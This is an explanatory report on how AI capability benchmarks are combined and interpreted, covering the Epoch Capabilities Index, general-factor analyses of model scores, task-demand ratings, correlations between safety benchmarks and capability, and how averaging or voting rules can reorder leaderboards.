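The author calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real jump in mathematics and coding from reasoning models could also explain it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated breakpoint, but that estimate rests on so few models that it could easily be off by several months. A fixed set of tests that is neither too hard for the models of 2023 nor too easy for those of 2026 would give a clearer answer. Epoch AI says the shortage of such tests is the main limit on its analysis.

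### What the fit takes for granted

The formula describes a model's capability with a single number. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a simplification, since Claude models, for instance, do better on coding tests and worse on image tests than the formula predicts.

It also needs enough overlap between the tests that different models took. The paper has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the 6,802 possible. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, has only 6% of its possible scores, or about six per entry, because it treats each thinking setting as a separate model.

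The Policy Lab wanted to estimate four abilities per model, but repeated runs gave different solutions. The runs agreed on what the four abilities were only after the Lab added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on the previous model in its family. One of the abilities was answering older kinds of questions. Nobody had run the eight benchmarks that best defined it on models released after mid-2024, so the newest models' values for that ability came from the added assumptions instead of from tests. The ECI estimates only one capability and doesn't need these assumptions, but it has similar gaps between old tests and new models. The Policy Lab suggests running the old benchmarks on current models, which would be a fairly cheap way to strengthen the links between them.

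A model can also have several scores on the same benchmark, from different testers or thinking settings. Epoch AI uses the best one, which favours models that are tested often. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the best of four runs will average about 3 points higher than a single run. Popular frontier models probably benefit most.

Epoch AI changed how it treats thinking settings. In an early version of the data, it listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 142.5 with a long thinking budget and 138.1 without thinking. By the summer of 2026, both settings had the same value, 146.9. Some of the increase came from refitting the scale with new data, which can change a model's value even when its benchmark scores stay the same. GPT-4.1, which has no thinking settings, rose from 136.3 to 137.5 over the same period.

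When models are compared using whole-benchmark scores, the result depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its questions get double the weight, even though the models' answers are the same. Suppose one benchmark implies a capability of 2 for a model and another, equally informative one implies 3. Together they give an estimate of 2.5, but splitting the second benchmark in two would raise it to about 2.7. Applying IRT to individual questions would avoid this, because splitting a benchmark doesn't change the number of questions.

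Epoch AI, which maintains the index, also chooses its benchmarks. It says it looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but acknowledges in its paper that the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The researchers left out tests at random and found that no single benchmark drives the trend. This does not show what would happen with a collection that had a different focus, because every subset came from the same pool.

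New benchmarks cause a similar problem at the bottom of the curve to the one saturated tests cause at the top. When nearly all models score close to zero, it is hard to tell whether a test is slightly or vastly too hard for them. With a slope of 1, a score of 2% puts the test's difficulty 3.9 units above the model's capability, and a score of 4% puts it 3.2 units above. Epoch AI thinks its fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests. If so, anyone who used those difficulties to predict when models will reach 50% would predict too late a date.

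### Fixing the links before adding the rest

Making scores from different tests comparable is called equating. Epoch AI estimates the whole scale at once, so a new test with few results can slightly shift all of it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds its scale in two stages. Its estimate of how fast the price of AI services has fallen at a given level of capability requires a scale that stays stable over time.

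In the first stage, Zhu connected older and newer models using only ten benchmarks, called anchors. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later ones, and the later scores had to vary enough to show that the test still separated models. In the second stage, Zhu held the anchors' difficulties and slopes fixed and placed everything else relative to them. The full data set had 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Zhu kept repeated scores as separate observations, which avoids the bias from choosing the best one.

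Fixed anchors prevent a poorly covered new benchmark from distorting the link between the two eras. But any fault in an anchor affects the whole scale, so Zhu tested them. Six of the nine anchors that the test could cover favoured or penalised models from particular release years, even after allowing for the models' overall capability. This pattern could have arisen because some models had seen the questions in training, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Developers had themselves reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

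Removing the six suspect anchors hardly changed the ranking of the 496 models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new capability estimates. But it did change the distances between models, which the price estimate depends on, so the estimated fall in prices at constant capability dropped from 59% a year to 32%. In Zhu's main analysis, which allows for uncertainty in each model's capability, the estimated fall dropped from 40% a year to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

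The average progress of the models on sale was much more stable. Between January 2025 and July 2026, it was 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and 1.55 without the six. The scale therefore seems more reliable for measuring how much typical models have improved than for judging whether one model's lead over a rival is twice as large as another's.

Zhu's scale and the ECI order models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models. They share much of their underlying data, so this mainly shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the fitting method. Zhu also fitted IRT proper to models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks with detailed records. The median rank correlation between these results and the main scale was lower, at 0.73. For chess puzzles it was only 0.10, so a model's general capability barely predicted how well it solved them.

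### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, this means that a ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (the share of the score it earns divided by the share it misses) by the same factor wherever the model starts. That factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

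*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on this scale are not equal gains in capability, because the distances depend on the choice of curve. When Epoch AI replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the data about as well. For models A, B and C above, a straight line as steep as the middle of the S-curve would put C 2.7 units above A instead of 3.9, with the same scores and the same order of models.

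Benchmark results cannot show whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially, even if the formula fits them perfectly. Replacing each capability C with K = e^C and adjusting the formula to match would leave every predicted score the same. But steady progress of 0.55 units a year in C would become growth of 73% a year in K, so a chart of the same models would show an exponential curve instead of a straight line.

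The essay compares this with a long-standing problem in education. When researchers combine tests for different school years into one scale, children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down with age depending on the method, and there is little evidence for choosing between the results. AI adds a complication because people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If scores on newer benchmarks rise more or less steeply with ability, the measured pace of progress can change as a result. The formula corrects for this only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve apart from its position and slope.

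The author accepts that the order of models on the scale is fairly trustworthy and that a different curve would probably not change the broad picture. The correlation between ECI values and simple ranks is about 0.97. Some claims about pace can also hold after a change of scale. A smooth conversion like the one from C to K can turn a straight line into a gradual curve, but it can't create a sudden bend. If the 2024 data showed a sharp break, the change of scale could not explain it, though a change in the tests at the same time could. With so few record-setting models, however, a sharp break is hard to distinguish from a gradual change.

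Expected benchmark scores express the size of a gain more concretely. Epoch AI estimates that a model that goes from 140 to 150 ECI points should improve from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Testers can check both predictions without agreeing on whether those ten points represent as large a gain as the previous ten.

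## Does one general ability explain most benchmark scores?

The ECI gives each model a single capability value. This works well only if models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others, and on the whole they do. Epoch AI compared 15 or 17 benchmarks (it gives both numbers) by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as coding and mathematics.

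*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme explanations to test against such data. Either each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, or one general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. Correlations around 0.7 rule out unrelated abilities but don't establish that there is one general ability.

### How correlations become a general factor

Suppose six models take three tests, with these made-up scores:

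| Model | Released | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2023 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| E | 2026 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| F | 2026 | 70 | 60 | 80 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.79. Principal component analysis (PCA) puts the tests on a common scale and then finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most, called the first component. Here the three weights come out equal, so the first component is simply an average. It accounts for 86% of the variation in the table. If all pairs among k tests have the same correlation r, that share is

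share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A large share is therefore mostly another way of saying that the average correlation is high.

Factor analysis is a close relative of PCA. It splits each score on a common scale into a part that the tests share and a part specific to one test:

score on test j = λ_j f + e_j

Here f is the model's value on the shared factor, λ_j (the loading) is how strongly test j depends on that factor, and e_j covers chance and the test's own quirks. If all tests have clearly positive loadings on one factor, it is a general factor. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only the factors that are larger than nearly all of their random counterparts.

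The general factor in the table is a fair summary, since models D, E and F beat A, B and C on average. But within each year, all three models have the same average, and the correlation between any two tests is −0.5. The factor therefore comes entirely from the gap in scores between 2023 and 2026. The scores would look the same whether developers improved one underlying ability in those years or worked on mathematics, coding and reading separately.

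Psychologists have debated this question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. One rival theory is that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores on any two tests correlate because the tests share some of those processes.

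Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws a similar distinction for AI. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, they have many unrelated abilities, each of which developers work on because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly alike in both worlds, but there is much less reason in the contingent one to expect a gain on 40 benchmarks to carry over to a 41st task that nobody has worked on.

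### The evidence for one large dimension

The largest dimension dominates in several studies. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent. The table also includes Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose work Kearns summarises.

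| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because some come from PCA and others from factor analysis. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% on another dataset, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concludes that a public leaderboard ranks models on "a single characteristic". The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's PCA of benchmarks created since 2023, in which the first component captured about half the variation.

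These shares are higher than in people, for whom a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between their tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 were subsets of MMLU, and the three that covered general knowledge correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were practically one test. Human batteries also include spatial puzzles, which theirs lacked. But even human verbal tests correlate with one another at only about 0.55 to 0.60.

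The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, is between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from MMLU. One of those sets correlated more strongly with European history, at 0.62. The sets have only 51 and 41 questions, so chance lowers their correlation. Correcting for this with the study's reliability figures raises it only to about 0.44, so two tests with the same label do not necessarily measure the same thing.

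A scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size or the computing power used to train it. Ruan and colleagues built an "observational" version that instead uses the model's values for the first three components, which together explained about 97% of the variation in scores. They fitted it to weaker models and used it to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside the original seven benchmarks. According to Kearns, these predictions were more accurate than those from computing power or model size. The components are useful for prediction even if nobody knows what abilities, if any, they correspond to.

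### Newer and larger models

Models released years apart differ on almost everything, so pooling them raises the correlations between benchmarks, as in the six-model example. Epoch AI points out that its data on METR's Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any other benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

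Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time from benchmark scores. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores over time and analyzed only how far each model scored above or below that line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the correlations between all ten pairs of benchmarks stayed positive.

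Zhu made the same adjustment to 96 models and settings on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop is −5 to 33 points, so its size is very uncertain. When Zhu kept only one setting per model, the drop was 24 points. The adjustment removes some real progress, because later models are better. In both studies, models that did unusually well for their release date on one test also tended to do so on others, though less consistently than the raw scores suggest.

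Differences in model size, like differences in release date, can produce a general factor. A developer's flagship and its cheapest model can come out on the same day and differ on every test. Ilić and Gignac selected their 591 models from a pool of 2,415, half of which had been on the leaderboard for less than five months, so years of progress probably don't explain much of their result. But the models they selected ranged from around 100 million to more than 200 billion parameters, and size had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the general factor.

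Kearns examined model size directly, using 4,395 open models and 19 BBH tasks. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variation. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

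Kearns's own comparison suggests that the change in the shape of the curve broke up the dominant factor, and that adding size did very little. With the S-shaped relationship but without size, the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. His model also predicted left-out tasks with a lower average error than Ruan and colleagues' method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The fall in correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters, though it leaves much of the correlation unexplained.

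### The evidence for more than one dimension

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis gives positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. One of the author's colleagues recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. Epoch AI takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world, because success in one area did not bring success in the others.

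Burnell and colleagues (2023) identified three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, in 29 AI models' results on HELM. Kearns notes that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell's team expected with so few AI models. The factors also correlated with one another. For example, AI models strong in comprehension tended to be strong in reasoning (correlation 0.51).

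Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. Its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 77% for those released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers starting to specialise. Each figure is based on seven models. The earlier period is also twice as long, so progress over time probably inflated the earlier figure more. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as scores approach the maximum, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between models. Specialisation could explain the fall, but these data can't separate it from the other explanations.

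Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that seven of the ten correlations among the remaining scores were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But when five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. Five unrelated tests treated this way would have a mean correlation of about −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The remaining positive correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate.

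Parallel analysis kept only one dimension in Krakauer's and Zhu's data, but small samples make further dimensions hard to detect. With Zhu's 96 models, a second dimension had to account for at least 13% of the total variation to be kept, and it accounted for about 8%. With Krakauer's 19 models, the threshold was about 30%, which no second dimension could reach because the first accounted for 90%. Kearns's analysis of 4,395 models kept five dimensions.

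Zhu also tested whether extra dimensions improve predictions by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other 11. For the four benchmarks closest to paid work, such as office tasks and customer service, a plain average of the other 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance, and most of the other eight benchmarks showed a similar one. However, the gain appeared only with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the plain average did better than the three factors.

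The limits of a single scale are easier to see when people are compared with models. The four-ability version of the ECI described in the previous section includes estimates for several groups of people. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract visual puzzles like ARC-AGI and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A scale with one ability per test-taker and one difficulty per test can't reproduce both results. The contrast is much weaker among models alone, because they mostly share the same strengths and weaknesses.

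### ADeLe: rating the tasks instead

Factor analysis can only detect abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model can follow a simple instruction and none can plan a week-long project, neither ability will show up as a factor. An easy problem that every model fails also adds nothing to the differences between them, so a strong general factor can coexist with the "jagged" performance that users notice, in which a model solves a hard problem and then fails an easy one.

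The ADeLe Team, which published its method in *Nature* in 2026, thinks jagged performance is inconsistent with there being only one to three underlying abilities. The method, ADeLe, defines 18 demands in advance, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each a question requires. A model's success rates at each level of each demand give a profile of 18 abilities. ADeLe predicts whether the model will solve a new question by comparing this profile with the question's ratings.

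The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models. It measured accuracy as the chance that a question the model solved had received a higher predicted probability of success than one it failed, so guessing would give 0.5. Depending on the model, accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 on kinds of task the team had not used in fitting, and from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks. The ratings can also show what a benchmark requires. For nine of 14 benchmarks, including sets of SAT and LSAT questions, the team found no overlap between the abilities the test was supposed to measure and those it did measure.

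ADeLe's main advantage for comparing generations is that a question's ratings don't change when new models are released. The ADeLe Team criticises ECI because its values can shift when Epoch AI adds other models or tests. But someone has to choose ADeLe's 18 demands and write the rating rules, so its ratings depend on those choices instead of on the tested models. The team replies that the initial list matters little as long as researchers check which demands predict performance. Hard questions also tend to be demanding in several ways at once, which could make it difficult to tell a lack of reasoning from a lack of knowledge. The most advanced of the 15 models tested was OpenAI's o1, so the results provide little evidence about the agents of 2026.

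### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

A general capability score can also show when a benchmark measures something other than what its name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to safety benchmarks, which are supposed to measure properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse. If scores on such a benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can present general capability gains as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

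Researchers ran principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and BBH. The first component explained 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark, adjusted so that higher always meant safer. They considered correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

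Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. The correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. The link with capability makes sense because people prefer correct and useful answers, and more capable models give more of them. Ren and colleagues conclude that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability and that intuition is a poor guide to which ones don't.

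A test's correlation with general capability can also be low or negative. More capable models tend to know more about every subject, including dangerous ones, so scores on a test that counts ignorance of biological weapons as safe should fall as models improve. A low correlation means that a test measures something other than general capability, but Ren and colleagues caution that it does not make the test a good one.

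The percentages are imprecise because there are so few models. Even if all 26 had a Chatbot Arena score, the 95% interval around 62% would run from roughly 30% to 80%, which includes the 40% cut-off. Pooling generations is a problem here too. Newer models may be both more capable and safer because developers did more work on both, in which case even a genuine safety test would correlate with capability. Krakauer's and Zhu's later work suggests removing the effect of release date before calculating the correlation.

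Zhu also recommends checking how well existing benchmarks predict any new one. For a safety test, the most useful part of the result would be what they can't predict. Two models with the same capability score may differ in how often they help with dangerous requests, and a developer who reports that difference can't get credit for safety just by training a larger model.

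## Can the averaging method change which model ranks first?

If one model beats another on every test, any sensible average will rank it higher. But models near the top of a leaderboard usually each win some tests, so their order can depend on how the scores are combined. Five methods of combining scores are common.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean over tests | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Mean over questions | (q₁s₁ + … + qₙsₙ) / (q₁ + … + qₙ) |
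| Mean after rescaling for chance | mean of 100 × (sⱼ − cⱼ) / (100 − cⱼ) |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) |
| Mean win rate | share of the other models it beats, averaged over the tests |

Here sⱼ is a model's percentage score on test j, qⱼ is the number of questions in that test, cⱼ is the score a guesser would get, and n is the number of tests. A publisher can also set weights by hand, as Artificial Analysis does for the four categories of its index.

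### GPT-4's average on AGIEval, recalculated

Zhong and colleagues published a zero-shot chain-of-thought average of 58.4 for GPT-4, which includes an extra SAT English run that omitted the reading passages. Excluding that run raises the average over the 20 tasks to 60.0. Weighting every question equally, instead of every task, then lowers it to 54.5.

The drop comes from MATH and the two sets of Chinese law questions, which have 1,000 questions each. These three make up 15% of the tasks but 37% of the questions, and GPT-4 averaged 36.5% on them, compared with 64.2% on the other 17. Their size is fairly arbitrary, because Zhong and colleagues cut all three down from larger datasets. If they had kept 200 questions from each and GPT-4 had done equally well on those, its average by question would have been 62.2%.

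Giving each task equal weight is also somewhat arbitrary. The Gaokao supplies nine of the 20 tasks because the team split it by subject and question format. This has little effect here, since averaging within each of the seven exam groups and then across the groups gives 60.6.

The next table applies three of the rules to the 20 tasks, all without worked examples. "Reasoning" means chain-of-thought prompting.

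| Rule | GPT-4, reasoning | ChatGPT, reasoning | Text-Davinci-003, reasoning | Text-Davinci-003, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tasks | 60.0 | 43.1 | 37.1 | 37.6 |
| Mean over questions | 54.5 | 38.4 | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| Geometric mean | 55.0 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 33.3 |

GPT-4 leads ChatGPT by 16 to 18 points under every rule, because it scored higher on all 20 tasks. The two Text-Davinci-003 columns are much closer, and their order depends on the rule. Reasoning helped that model on some of the largest tasks, such as MATH and the English civil service questions, but lowered seven of its nine Gaokao scores. It therefore looks slightly helpful when every question counts equally and slightly harmful when every task does. It looks more harmful under the geometric mean, entirely because of one task with 118 fill-in-the-blank questions, where the score fell from 17.0% to 4.2%.

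### Rescaling for chance changes the weights

A score of 50% is no better than guessing on a test with two options per question, but may be excellent on one with open answers. The Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face compared freely downloadable models, at first used raw scores that didn't account for this, as a maintainer confirmed to Abulaphia in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*. For the second version, the maintainers rescaled the scores before averaging them, so that guessing scored 0 and the maximum was 100, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a maintainer tells Ilyasch2 that benchmarks with several parts need a separate chance level for each part. For example, the chance level is 50% for a set of murder mysteries with two choices.

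The formula follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest blindly. With scores written as fractions, it will get

s = k + (1 − k)c

and solving for k gives (s − c) / (1 − c), the rescaled score. A model that can rule out some wrong options doesn't fit this picture, so the rescaled score is only a rough estimate of what it knows.

Rescaling scores so that random guessing earns zero can change which model ranks first, because it gives more weight to tests that are easier to guess. One raw point becomes two points on a two-option test, 1.33 on a four-option test and one on an open-ended test. Suppose model A scores 80 on a two-option test and 30 on an open-ended one, while model B scores 70 and 42. B has the higher raw average, 56 to 55. After rescaling, A has 60 and 30, B has 40 and 42, and A leads by 45 to 41.

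### Geometric means punish weak spots

A geometric mean depends on ratios, so going from 5% to 10% on a test counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. A model that scores 90 and 40 on two tests has a higher arithmetic mean than one that scores 62 and 64 (65 against 63), but a lower geometric mean (60 against 63). A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. GPT-Fathom reports a score of 0.0 for the original GPT-3 on HumanEval, so the model's geometric mean would be zero on any suite that included that test.

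Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How Not to Lie with a Benchmark*, re-ranked the systems on GLUE, SuperGLUE and two multilingual suites by their geometric and harmonic means. Both means penalise low scores more than the arithmetic mean does, and the harmonic mean, n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ), penalises them most. They concluded that models had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE. Whether that verdict is fairer depends on the use, because a system's weakest result matters more to someone who needs one system for every task than to someone who can use a different system for each.

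### A win rate depends on who else is listed

HELM, Stanford's suite of 16 core scenarios, ranked models by mean win rate, which avoids adding up points from unlike tests. (According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the framework has been in maintenance mode since June 2026.) The weakness of the method shows up with four models and three tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
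|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 50 | 68.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 56 | 50.3 | – | 0.44 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 53 | 44.3 | – | 0.11 |

With only A and B in the comparison, A wins two of the three tests, a win rate of 0.67. When C and D join, A beats all three rivals on the first two tests and none on the third, so its win rate stays at 0.67. B beats two of its three rivals on the first two tests and all three on the third, so its win rate rises to (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 0.78. B now ranks first, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed and C and D are both weaker on average.

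In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in HELM's results for 37 models. The top two, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's XXL, swapped places depending on whether the list included a smaller Cohere model. They expect such cases to be common because developers often release one model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths but do slightly worse on everything, so the largest version beats them on every test, while a rival beats them only on some. In principle, a developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly damaged copies of its own model.

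How tests are grouped can also change the ranking. In an example from the same paper, one model wins the first two of four datasets and its rival wins the other two. Merging the first two into a single scenario turns this 2–2 tie into a 2–1 win for the rival.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every method of combining voters' rankings has some defect of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. No rule that uses only the rankings on each test can meet all of these conditions:

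- **Non-dictatorship:** no single test settles every comparison whatever the other tests show.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if every test ranks A above B, the final ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two.
- **Universality:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three tests and three models.

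Mean win rate violates the independence condition. Comparing models two at a time satisfies it but may not produce a ranking. Suppose one test ranks the models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the results form a cycle.

The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic and geometric means because they use the sizes of the scores. A model's total depends only on its own results, so adding another model can't reorder the existing ones. But using either mean requires assuming that points on different tests are comparable. With the arithmetic mean, gaining ten points on an easy test exactly offsets losing ten on a hard one. Zhang and Hardt point out that it therefore rewards progress where progress is easiest, and that a test with unusually spread-out scores can dominate the total. If models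 range from 20 to 90 on one test and from 85 to 88 on another, the first will decide nearly every comparison. Dividing each test's scores by their spread would correct this imbalance, but the spread depends on which models are listed, so adding a model could again reorder the others.

Even points on the same test may not be equally valuable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that for a task like making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative, and a higher success rate would matter much less. An average of several tests has the same problem.

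### What voting rules do to real leaderboards

Several researchers accept Arrow's limits and look for the least bad voting rule. *What are the best Systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) combines each task's ranking of the systems into one overall ranking. According to *Metritocracy* (2025), its method is the Borda count. With 30 systems, this gives 29 points for first place on a task, 28 for second and so on. It approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the tasks on the fewest pairs of systems but takes too long to compute for long lists. On more than 270,000 real and synthetic scores, Colombo and colleagues found that their method was more robust than the mean and led to different conclusions about which systems were best.

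*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied eight voting rules to GLUE, SuperGLUE and a video benchmark. The simplest, plurality, counts only first places. The Copeland rule scores each system by the number of systems it beats head to head minus the number it loses to. On GLUE, all five rules in the paper's main comparison ranked the same system first as the mean did, but one of the other rules, which favors the system that comes last least often, ranked a different system first. The human baseline on GLUE rose from 15th by the mean to second under plurality. On SuperGLUE, three of the five rules ranked humans first, while the mean ranked a model first.

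Both human results arose because people were the best at several tasks and mediocre at others, which helps in a count of first places and hurts in an average. Neither ranking is wrong, but the claim that machines had overtaken people on these suites depended partly on using the mean.

Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added the rest one by one, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already on the list. They repeated this 50 times.

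| Rule | GLUE (30 systems) | SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |

Under the Borda count, more than a quarter of the 28 additions on GLUE changed the order. The order changed less often under the Copeland method, but some systems tied. Under plurality, most systems tied because few win any task.

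Task weights can matter as much as the aggregation rule. For ten of the 22 SuperGLUE systems, Rofin and colleagues found weights that would let that system win or tie every head-to-head comparison. One of the ten, Google's T5, needed half the weight on each of two tasks and none on the rest. No weights achieved this for the other 12 systems, which is a stronger reason to reject a system than a low average.

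### Diverse suites have fragile rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how much a suite's ranking can change when the way the models compare on each individual test stays the same. They used seven suites that average scores and eleven that use win rates. Their measure of diversity is 0 when every test ranks the models identically and 1 when the rankings look random.

For suites that average scores, the researchers replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that test but should not change their order. A search program then looked for how much to corrupt each test to change the overall ranking most. For win-rate suites, it looked for the weaker models whose inclusion would most change the top 20% of the ranking.

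| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (first version) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of swapped pairs across the suites that average scores, and 0.61 across the win-rate suites. In over half of the win-rate suites, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the positions in the top group's ranking.

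These are worst cases. The search could randomise up to 99% of a test's answers, which is practically the same as deleting the test, and few people would call that an irrelevant change. When at least half the answers had to stay intact, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still swapped, and one model moved by 45% of the list. That suite may also look unusually fragile because Zhang and Hardt kept only its top 100 models out of thousands. When models have similar averages, strong results on some tests must offset weak results on others, so their rankings vary more from test to test.

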